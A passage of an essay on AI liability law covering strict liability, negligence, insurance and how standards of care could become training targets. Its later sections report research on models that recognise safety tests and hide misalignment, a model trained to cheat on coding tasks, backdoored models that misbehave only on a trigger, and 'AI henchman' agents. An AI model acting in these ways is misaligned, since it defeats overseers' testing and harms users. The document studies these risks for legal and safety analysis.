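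### Harm larger than the firm

Strict liability gives a firm too little reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it, because the firm cannot pay more than it has. Suppose the $10 million of expected harm in the first example is a 1% chance each year of a $1 billion accident. Spending $2 million, $4 million or $9 million lowers that chance to 0.5%, 0.2% or 0.1% respectively. The firm is worth $500 million, so that is the most it can lose.

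| Safety spending | Firm's expected cost under strict liability | Firm's expected cost if spending 4 counts as reasonable care |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 9 | 9.5 | 9 |

The firm spends 2 under strict liability but 4 under negligence, because at 4 it has taken reasonable care and owes nothing. This supports Ramakrishnan's view that strict liability probably gives firms near insolvency worse incentives than negligence does. But neither rule would lead a firm worth $100 million to take precautions, because it would expect to pay only $1 million a year without them.

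Weil recognises that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that a disaster killing a million people would exhaust any developer's money and insurance. He therefore proposes punitive damages for near misses. In his example, a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial, and the system manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer severe side effects and sue. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted the system to deceive anyone. A more capable system with the same fault might have hidden it until it could do far more damage, and Weil would make the responsible firm pay for that risk as well as for the injuries.

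*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* says firms should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $100 million a year. If it also has a 1 in 10 chance each year of a near miss, there would be 1,000 near misses for every disaster, and a court could cover the risk by awarding $1 billion in punitive damages for each near miss. If there were only 10 near misses for every disaster, the court would have to award $100 billion each time, which might itself bankrupt the developer. Weil uses the same two ratios to show that his proposal depends on frequent near misses, and says that if they turn out to be rare, regulators may have to approve models before release.

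A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and expert witnesses could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. And a developer could train away the small failures that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger, as Weil accepts in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would base the damages largely on how much reducing the small harm would tend to reduce the large one. But a court would find that connection hard to measure, especially if the developer had learned to hide it.

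### Developers that publish their models

Strict liability is hardest to justify for developers that publish a model's weights, because anyone can then modify the model. Suppose the firm in the first example publishes its weights, and everyone who causes harm with the model removes the safeguards first. The expected harm is $10 million however much the firm spends on safeguards, so strict liability discourages the firm from publishing without encouraging it to improve them.

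Ramakrishnan imagines that a university carelessly adapts a model to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient is harmed, he thinks the university may have to pay, but not the original developer, unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. Courts have refused to hold component makers liable for other firms' defective products when the components themselves were not defective, partly because no insurer could foresee every use. A general-purpose model has even more possible uses than a valve or a pump.

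Weil thinks a developer could plausibly be liable when someone uses its published model to do harm, even if that person has modified it somewhat. But he concedes that liability can't cover some indirect effects. Publishing a model may help competitors catch up, which may lead other companies to rush out unsafe products. The victims of those products could not sue the firm that published the model. He also worries that developers may move to countries with weaker rules, where victims would struggle to collect damages.

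### What the economic models assume

In the examples so far, the victims take no part in the activity that harms them. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, shows that strict liability may achieve much less when the victims also help to cause the harm. In his model, all vehicles drive themselves and every accident involves two of them. Suppose Ann and Bob each lose $25,000 when their cars collide, so the accident costs society $50,000. Under strict liability, each pays the other $25,000, which leaves each of them $25,000 worse off, as if there were no liability. Making the manufacturers pay doesn't help, because they add the expected damages to what they charge their customers.

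A fault rule leads manufacturers to make cars safe enough, but people still travel too much because each considers only $25,000 of the $50,000 that an accident costs. Shavell proposes that damages go to the state. Each person in an accident then bears their own $25,000 loss and pays the state another $25,000, so people take the full cost into account when they choose a car and decide how far to travel.

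This result doesn't apply to a pedestrian, who has no car and no manufacturer to pay on his behalf. Nor does it apply to most people whom a chatbot or a diagnostic system injures. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, object that victims would go without compensation and would have no reason to sue. Under their own rule, manufacturer residual liability, a careless operator or victim bears the loss, and the manufacturer pays when both were careful. Their model assumes that a human operator has at least some control over the robot, so it leaves out fully autonomous machines. It gives the expected harm as

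(w × z / r) × p × L,

where w and z are how much the operator and the victim do, r is the manufacturer's spending on research, p is the probability of an accident and L is the loss. Research appears only once however much people use the robot, because a safer design stays safe. If people's care stays the same, the best level of research is the square root of w × z × p × L, so it is worth doubling research when people use the robot four times as much.

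Guerra and colleagues find that the rule gives operators and victims the right incentives to be careful and manufacturers the right incentives to do research. But the manufacturer pays only when the people involved were careful. If most operators approve whatever a robot suggests, the manufacturer will seldom have to pay and will have less reason to make the robot safer.

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) examines such overconfidence. In its model, a user buys advice from an AI system, makes the final decision herself and may harm a third party. If she judges the system's accuracy correctly, making her fully liable is best. Suppose a hospital is liable for the harm in the first example. It would pay the developer $3 million more for a system that causes $2 million of harm than for one that causes $5 million, so the developer has good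 reason to spend the extra $2 million on the safer system. But if the hospital wrongly believes that both systems are almost perfect, it won't pay more for the safer one. Making the developer bear part of the liability can then help, though not always.

Ordinary negligence may work well enough while cars with and without human drivers share the road. Talley's *Automatorts* (2019) models this period and finds that several familiar negligence rules can give everyone the right incentives, although some states would have to reform their law and courts would have to reconsider what they expect of human drivers too.

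*Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2020) models a single company deciding how much to invest in the safety of self-driving cars, when to launch them and what to charge, using figures from the American car market. Stricter liability makes the cars safer in the long run, but it also delays the launch and slows sales, which gives the company less reason to invest in safety early on. If liability is too strict, the company never develops the cars. In the model, the early losses outweigh the later gains. A negligence rule with a well-chosen safety standard encourages early investment without making the cars less safe later. The model is the best theoretical support for the complaint that strict liability slows innovation, but its result depends on there being only one company. Several companies racing to launch might well release cars too early, and delaying them could then be an advantage.

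Baker and Parameswaran (2023), in *Reasonableness*, give a reason not to raise the standard for more capable actors. In their model, two people work towards a goal, and neither knows how much of a burden care is for the other. A planner does best by setting a common standard and relaxing it for the least able, but never raising it for the most able. The argument applies better to a junction, where human and automated drivers must predict each other, than to a chatbot giving medical advice on its own.

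### Insurance and evidence from real firms

Compulsory insurance could partly solve the bankruptcy problem. If the $500 million firm had to insure against the whole $1 billion accident, an insurer that could see its precautions would charge about $5 million if the firm spent $2 million on safety, but only $2 million if it spent $4 million. The firm would then spend $4 million. Weil now proposes insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). Without a reliable way to measure both the danger and the precautions, the insurer would charge careful and careless firms the same.

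Weil rejects a liability cap like the one the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets for nuclear accidents in America. A cap can help ensure that some money is available for victims, but it gives a company no reason to prevent harm above the limit.

Insurance also affects whether strict liability helps victims. In the first example, the risk-utility test and strict liability lead to the same precautions, so strict liability only moves $2 million of harm from the victims to the firm. If lawyers and insurers charge $1 million for that transfer, the total cost rises from $6 million to $7 million. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could therefore hurt the people it is meant to protect, if the higher cost of insuring them against injury outweighs the gain in safety. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would instead make manufacturers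 and deployers pay for physical injuries regardless of fault. One of his reasons is that health insurers don't charge people more for using risky AI products, so consumers have no financial reason to avoid those products.

Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, considers two alternatives that rely less on lawsuits: giving firms immunity in return for outside audits, and compensating victims regardless of fault. In the first example, immunity would work if the auditor required the firm to spend $4 million. A compensation fund would pay victims quickly, but it would make firms more careful only if dangerous firms had to contribute more.

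Little is known about how insurers treat AI in practice. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, for use from January 2026. The exclusions show that some insurers want to be able to refuse the risk, but they don't show how many do so or whether developers have become more careful as a result.

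The evidence on how liability changes firms' behaviour comes from other industries and is mixed. Dawid and Muehlheusser describe a 1988 survey in which about a third of firms said the threat of liability had led them to make products safer, and just as many said it had stopped them introducing new ones. In American health care, innovation fell after reforms that reduced liability. But among suppliers to makers of medical implants, greater liability strongly reduced innovation. The Cato Institute's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* summarises research finding that medical device companies temporarily introduced fewer new products after being sued.

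The risk to a company's reputation may deter it more than the money it could lose in a lawsuit, as it did in studies Ramakrishnan cites. This slightly favours negligence, because a claimant who must prove carelessness has more reason to find out what went on inside the company and make it public. But victims who don't have to prove fault may still look for it to win punitive damages. The Raines, for example, allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week.

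## What each standard would ask of a model in training

Liability makes an AI system safer only if the developer can change how the system behaves. A developer can give a model written instructions, but most of the model's habits come from training. The developer therefore needs a training target, meaning the behaviour that its data, instructions and rewards push the model towards. Each legal standard suggests a different target, and some targets are much easier than others to turn into a score.

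### How training shapes behaviour

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The developer then gives it examples of good answers to imitate. Then the model writes several answers to the same question, a grader (a person or another model) scores or ranks them, and training makes answers like the highest-rated ones more likely. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues explain in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) that graders judge answers against written specifications, which usually come from the developer.

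Imitation copies bad examples along with good ones. Suppose 90 of 100 training answers to a man with chest pain tell him to see a doctor, and the other 10 tell him he has pulled a muscle. If p is the probability that the model tells him to see a doctor, imitation training minimises

−0.9 × ln(p) − 0.1 × ln(1 − p).

The minimum is at p = 0.9, so a perfect imitator gives the dangerous answer one time in ten. The developer can delete the ten bad examples, but it needs a standard to identify them. Training with rewards also requires a standard, because somebody has to tell the grader what to look for.

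### From legal standards to training targets

Judges and scholars developed standards of care to decide who pays after an accident, and said little about training. The targets in this table are therefore inferences from the legal tests.

| Standard | Possible training target | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | Imitate what people typically do in the same situation | Copies common carelessness |
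| Reasonable person | Reward what graders think a careful person would do | Depends on who the graders are |
| Professional | Score answers against a checklist written by experts | Experts must say which items are essential |
| Reasonable machine | Do at least as well as rival systems on the same test | Rivals may share the same faults |
| Hand formula | Subtract expected harm from the reward | Nobody knows the probabilities well |
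| Product liability | Test versions with and without each safeguard, and record why the developer rejected the others | Says little about any single answer |

Developers already compare models with typical people in testing. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) tested 11 language models on tasks that involved choosing which material to use, and gave comparable tasks to people with no legal training. The comparison helps to show whether a model has a fault of its own or the task would confuse anyone. But even if a model infringed copyright only as often as the average untrained person, the copyright owners could still sue.

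For the reasonable person standard, the wording of the grader's question matters. A grader asked which of two answers is better may choose the friendlier one. If the question is instead what a careful person would have told the user, the grader has to think about what will happen if the user follows the advice.

A professional checklist needs careful weighting. Suppose nurses write one for conversations about a possible stroke, with 4 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 1 point each for six other things, such as asking when the symptoms began and explaining the likely cause. An answer that does all six but never mentions an ambulance scores 6, while one that says only "call an ambulance now" scores 4. Training on this checklist would teach the model to prefer the more thorough answer, even though it is dangerous. The nurses could prevent this by failing any answer that doesn't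 tell the user to call an ambulance.

To apply the Hand formula, a developer could score each answer by

V − P × L,

where V is its value to the user, P is the probability that it causes an injury and L is the cost of that injury. Suppose a quick answer about a painkiller is worth $20 and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $5 million injury. Its score is 20 − 50 = −30. If the model first asks what other medicines the user takes, the answer is less convenient and worth only $15, but the chance of injury falls to 1 in a million and the score is 15 − 5 = 10. Training would favour asking. The Hand formula agrees, because the question costs $5 and prevents $45 of expected harm. But if the developer's estimates of both probabilities are ten times too low, the scores become 15 and 14.5, and training favours the dangerous answer.

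Under product liability, the developer would compare whole versions of the model. It could train one version with an extra month of safety training and one without, count the dangerous answers and needless refusals from each, and record why it chose the one it released. The record would help a developer that had chosen sensibly and hurt one that had rejected a much safer version to save a little money. *Operational Agency* (2026) connects this test with the Hand formula, where the burden B becomes the cost of filters, human oversight and limits on what an agent can do. It also considers it strong evidence of negligence if a developer did not attack its own model to find weaknesses.

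Some safeguards don't depend on how the model is trained. The approval steps in Yao's Reasonable Agent Standard can be ordinary software that blocks a payment until the user agrees to it.

### Reasonable behaviour as a research goal

Rane (2024) argues in *Position* that AI researchers should make reasonable behaviour an explicit goal. People can be intelligent without being reasonable, and vice versa, but she thinks researchers mostly measure intelligence. They also tend to count a model's mistakes without studying what kind they are. Rane would ask whether a person could understand a mistake, work around it and limit the damage.

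The kind of mistake an AI makes matters when a person checks its work. A nurse reviewing a model's notes will look for a wrong dose, but may not think to check whether the model invented a test result. When nobody checks, an ordinary mistake can do just as much harm as a strange one.

Rane draws many of her examples from contract law, where courts ask how a reasonable person would have understood someone's words. In *Embry v. Hargadine, McKittrick Dry Goods Co.* (1907), an employee said he would quit unless the company renewed his contract. The president replied, "go ahead, you're all right", and told him not to worry. The employee stayed, and the company later fired him. The court held that the contract had been renewed, even though the president said he had never meant to renew it. In *Leonard v. Pepsico* (2000), by contrast, a teenager lost his claim to a fighter jet that a television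 advertisement had jokingly offered for reward points.

An AI agent needs to judge what words would reasonably be taken to mean, so that it understands its user and avoids making promises by accident. Court decisions could provide training examples, since each one pairs somebody's words with a court's view of their reasonable meaning. But they would be an unrepresentative sample, because people rarely go to court over words that everyone understands the same way.

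A harder problem is that training needs numbers, while courts often refuse to put numbers on reasonableness. Rane describes a Nevada criminal trial in which the judge told jurors that proof beyond reasonable doubt was about seven and a half on a scale of ten. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1983, calling the concept "inherently qualitative". Rane doubts that a small set of metrics can capture reasonable behaviour. Ranking avoids part of this problem because a grader can judge one answer more reasonable than another without scoring either, and the training method turns many such choices into a numerical reward.

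Rane does not want every AI system to behave like a reasonable person. A program that plays Go or predicts the shapes of proteins is useful because it finds solutions people would not. She also warns against applying one country's idea of what is reasonable in other countries. An American system that looks for poachers in drone footage of African wildlife parks may not distinguish them from farmers who shoot predators to protect their livestock. Graders from one country would be prone to the same mistake, since they might judge the farmers unreasonable without knowing why they carry guns.

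### The easiest reading to compute

"Reasonable" has several meanings, and a developer may choose one because it is cheap to measure. Sheppard (2021), in *The Reasonableness Machine*, examines this temptation in the courts, by imagining that a computer replaces the jury when it decides whether someone acted reasonably. He identifies five readings of the test:

- average conduct, which compares the defendant with what people usually do
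- the Hand test, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the risk
- conventionalism, which relies on a community's shared norms
- moral approaches, which ask how people ought to behave
- a deflationary reading, on which the test has little content of its own.

Sheppard expects supporters of automation to be drawn to formulaic readings such as averageness, even though few lawyers accept them, because they are cheaper to turn into code. The vagueness of the legal test makes it easier to adopt such readings. If a legislature replaced a clear rule with a simpler one, people would notice the change, but officials can adopt a new reading of "reasonable" and say that they are applying the old test. Much depends on what people will accept. In Sheppard's deliberately absurd example, courts could automate lawsuits today if everyone were willing to settle them by spinning a wheel of fortune.

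A developer could do something similar in training, although Sheppard does not discuss this. It could announce that its model behaves reasonably but measure how closely the model's answers match typical human ones. Typical answers are easy to find in large numbers, whereas someone has to interpret shared norms and moral judgments. Outsiders would need to see the grader's instructions and some of its decisions to tell which reading of "reasonable" the developer had used.

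Sheppard also predicts that better technology will bring mainstream readings back into favour by making them cheaper. Language models have largely done this for training, because a developer can now ask a model whether an answer respects a community's norms almost as cheaply as it can compare the answer with an average. But even with better technology, a developer that relies on its own model as the grader gives members of the public none of the say in what counts as reasonable that they have through jury service.

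### Can a model judge what is reasonable?

A model grader may apply the word "reasonable" differently from a jury. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, tested this by repeating three earlier experiments with language models in place of people. Asking a model about a famous case such as *Leonard v. Pepsico* would show little, because the decision is probably in its training data. A model given two versions of a story together may also infer which difference the researcher cares about. Arbel therefore showed each version in a separate session with no memory of the others, and measured how the average judgment changed between versions.

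One of the experiments was Jaeger's 2021 study of custom and cost in negligence cases. Seven models each judged four versions of the case while playing 99 invented people, such as a 61-year-old married homeowner with a high school education. They also judged the same versions without playing anyone, which brought the total to 5,529 usable answers. The table shows how many points each factor moved the negligence score on a 21-point scale.

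| Who judged | Precaution is common (90% take it, not 10%) | Precaution is worth its cost |
|---|---|---|
| People in Jaeger's study | 4.98 | 1.11 (not significant) |
| Models playing invented people | 9.71 | 4.41 |
| Models playing nobody | 8.50 | 6.75 |

Like people, the models gave common practice more weight than cost, and six of the seven did so individually when they played invented people. But they exaggerated the effect of both. Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than at judging how much it matters. He suggests using them as a rough check on a judge's intuition, or as a cheap substitute for a mock jury.

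The exaggeration could matter a great deal in training. A grader that shares it would penalize a model too harshly for skipping a common precaution and too lightly for skipping a rare one. If few chatbots ask about other medicines before recommending a painkiller, the grader might not penalize a model that also fails to ask. Judge Hand rejected this reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper*. The table also shows that a developer can change the standard without meaning to. When the models were not asked to play anyone, cost affected their judgments nearly as much as common practice did, so a change in the grader's instructions that has nothing to do with negligence could move the target from custom towards the Hand formula.

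Even a grader that copied people's judgments perfectly might not be a good one. In another of Arbel's experiments, models, like people, treated a lie about something important to a buyer as undermining consent less than a lie about the essential nature of the deal. A grader that did the same might be too lenient with a sales agent that lies about something important to the buyer.

Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, put a question about a reasonable person directly into training. He trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, to cheat on coding tasks, which in earlier research had made models behave badly in unrelated conversations too. During the training, the model also reviewed its own answers against an ethical question. When it judged an answer unethical, the method paired that answer with a better one and trained the model to prefer the better one. The whole procedure minimised

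L = L(task) + λ × L(preference),

where L(task) measures how badly the model imitates the coding examples, L(preference) measures how weakly it prefers the better answers, and λ was 0.1, so that ethics did not swamp the task. After training, a larger model scored its answers to 24 ordinary questions. The average was 91 out of 100 with the ethical review and 85 without it, and the model learned to cheat on the coding tasks just as well either way. Training on good examples alone, without the bad ones for contrast, did not work.

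Kolář's main experiment used a question based on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He then tried asking what a law-abiding reasonable person would do, or what Jesus would do, and found that the choice made almost no difference. Developers may therefore not need perfect wording to prevent obvious misconduct. But the result is weak evidence about negligence, because a threat or a malicious lie would be wrong under any of these standards. The choice of standard could matter much more in negligence lawsuits, which involve less clear-cut issues, such as whether a chatbot should have asked one more question about a man's breathing.

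### Training AI to follow the law

A more ambitious target is to train a model to follow the law as a whole, including negligence law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues contrast an agent that refuses to break the law with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when doing so benefits the person it works for. A drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped by the police does the same. An AI henchman would avoid harm that victims could easily trace to the person it works for, but be less careful about other harm.

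If a developer based the Hand formula penalty on the damages it expected to pay, instead of the harm it expected the model to cause, it could accidentally train the model to protect the developer at other people's expense. The model would learn to prefer injuries that nobody would sue over. The developer has a financial reason to use expected damages.

O'Keefe and colleagues would have agents give priority to basic criminal, constitutional and tort law rather than obey every law perfectly. They would let an agent run some legal risk, and they think the case for requiring it to follow the law is strongest when it does the work of a government official. They argue that modern models can reason about laws in ordinary language, so developers do not have to translate statutes into code.

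More than forty scholars discussed reasonableness as a target for AI behaviour at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants found the target attractive because reasonableness appears throughout the law, so an agent that behaved reasonably would already comply with much of it. Some also doubted whether human behaviour is a high enough standard. One proposal would require less care from a developer if its AI had behaved more reasonably. This would reward good training, but a developer that had done almost no testing could benefit from a model that happened to behave well.

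Kolt and colleagues describe three ways to use law in designing AI. Developers can train systems to comply with particular rules, such as the medical standard of care for a diagnostic system. They can borrow judges' methods for interpreting vague rules. Or they can model systems on legal relationships, for example by giving them an agent's duty to ask about unclear instructions. Kolt and colleagues regard compliance with the law as a minimum and do not want it to replace liability.

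Early tests suggest that models do not automatically comply with the law. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used 60 harmless requests, expanded to 600 with variations, that an office agent could carry out either legally or illegally under EU law. The requests covered six areas, including data protection, discrimination and consumer protection. Seven models, all since overtaken, acted legally in 38% to 55% of runs. Among three versions of one model, the smallest did best. Giving another model the text of the relevant law made little difference, which shows that a model can break a rule even when it has been given the text. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers had to discard many runs in which a model did not use the necessary tool.

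*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested whether AI agents fulfil their duties to the people they represent. The agents negotiated refunds, bills, deposits and sales in 1,764 scenarios, which combined 252 situations with seven tactics for the other side. They had to protect their client's private information, get consent where necessary and follow instructions as they changed. Across all the models, 48% of the agreements breached at least one duty, with individual models ranging from 18% to 96%. Simple rule-based agents succeeded without a breach 92% of the time, so the task was possible.

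Liu found that models ranked in much the same order whether they were judged by how often they reached a deal or by how often they succeeded faithfully. A developer that rewarded deals would therefore seem to be choosing the right models, even though nearly half the clients with a deal had a possible complaint. In the tests with rule-based agents, a breach as small as one sentence revealing the client's limit wiped out everything the agent had gained by negotiating. Liu tried remedies on only one model, and neither better instructions nor a software guard helped much, which is a reason not to rely on approval steps alone.

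### What developers publish

The largest developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. According to Kolt and colleagues, Anthropic's original constitution took principles from sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and gave little guidance on what to do when they conflicted. The Model Spec requires models to comply with applicable law and ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Kolt and colleagues object that it explains a principle such as upholding fairness with only a few short scenarios, whereas a court would have a long line of decided cases.

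Anthropic's revised constitution, published in January 2026, comes closer to a legal standard of care. It suggests that Claude consider how a conscientious and capable professional would act in its position, then allow for the ways it differs from a person. Such a professional does careful work even when nobody will check it. This test resembles the professional standard but is stricter, since a doctor can avoid liability by following an accepted practice that the most conscientious doctors have abandoned. Allowing for Claude's differences also fits Chagal-Feferkorn's adapted version of the human standard.

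These documents set targets but do not show that a model meets them. A claimant could still use them in court to argue that a chatbot's answer fell short of its developer's own standard, much as the family in *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI* relies on OpenAI's safety metrics. If courts gave this argument too much weight, developers would have a reason to publish vaguer or less demanding standards.

### How a model can miss the target

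Graders can reward an answer for looking careful. Suppose one answer to a man with an embolism lists nine possible causes, recommends rest and adds three warnings, while another says only that he should go to hospital now. A grader without medical training might prefer the long answer. Telling graders the diagnosis would help them see which answer was right, but hindsight would also make them too harsh on answers that were sensible given what he had typed. It might be better to show doctors only the conversation, and use the diagnosis to check how well they grade.

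A low standard can also stop a model from improving, depending on whether the developer applies it to the overall rate of bad answers or to each answer. If the target is to give dangerous advice no more often than nurses do, training has nothing left to correct once the model matches them, just as a firm stops spending on safety when it reaches the human rate of harm. If the grader fails every answer that a careful nurse would not have given, training still penalizes each remaining bad answer, however good the model's average is. Neither target rewards the model for catching something that even a careful nurse would miss.

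Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Kolt and colleagues note that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing their safety and that they sometimes conceal their misalignment.

Suppose a model gives no dangerous answer in 1,000 test conversations about medical symptoms, but in 960 of them its written reasoning mentions a possible test. If all 1,000 are good evidence, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous answers is below 0.3%. If only the other 40 count, the limit rises to about 7%. This may be too pessimistic, because the model may behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test. But it might also suspect a test without writing it down, including in some of those 40 conversations.

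Kolář's self-review method had a related weakness. When he applied it to a model that another team had trained to misbehave only after a particular trigger, it detected nothing wrong until the trigger appeared. Developers can get better evidence by reviewing real conversations after release, while protecting users' privacy, but by then some users may already have been harmed.

The problem is worse for claims about a model's design than for claims about a single answer. A court judging a single answer can read the conversation in which the harm occurred, so it does not need to know how the model behaves in tests. But a developer that defends its design with good test results has to show that the model behaves the same way with real users.
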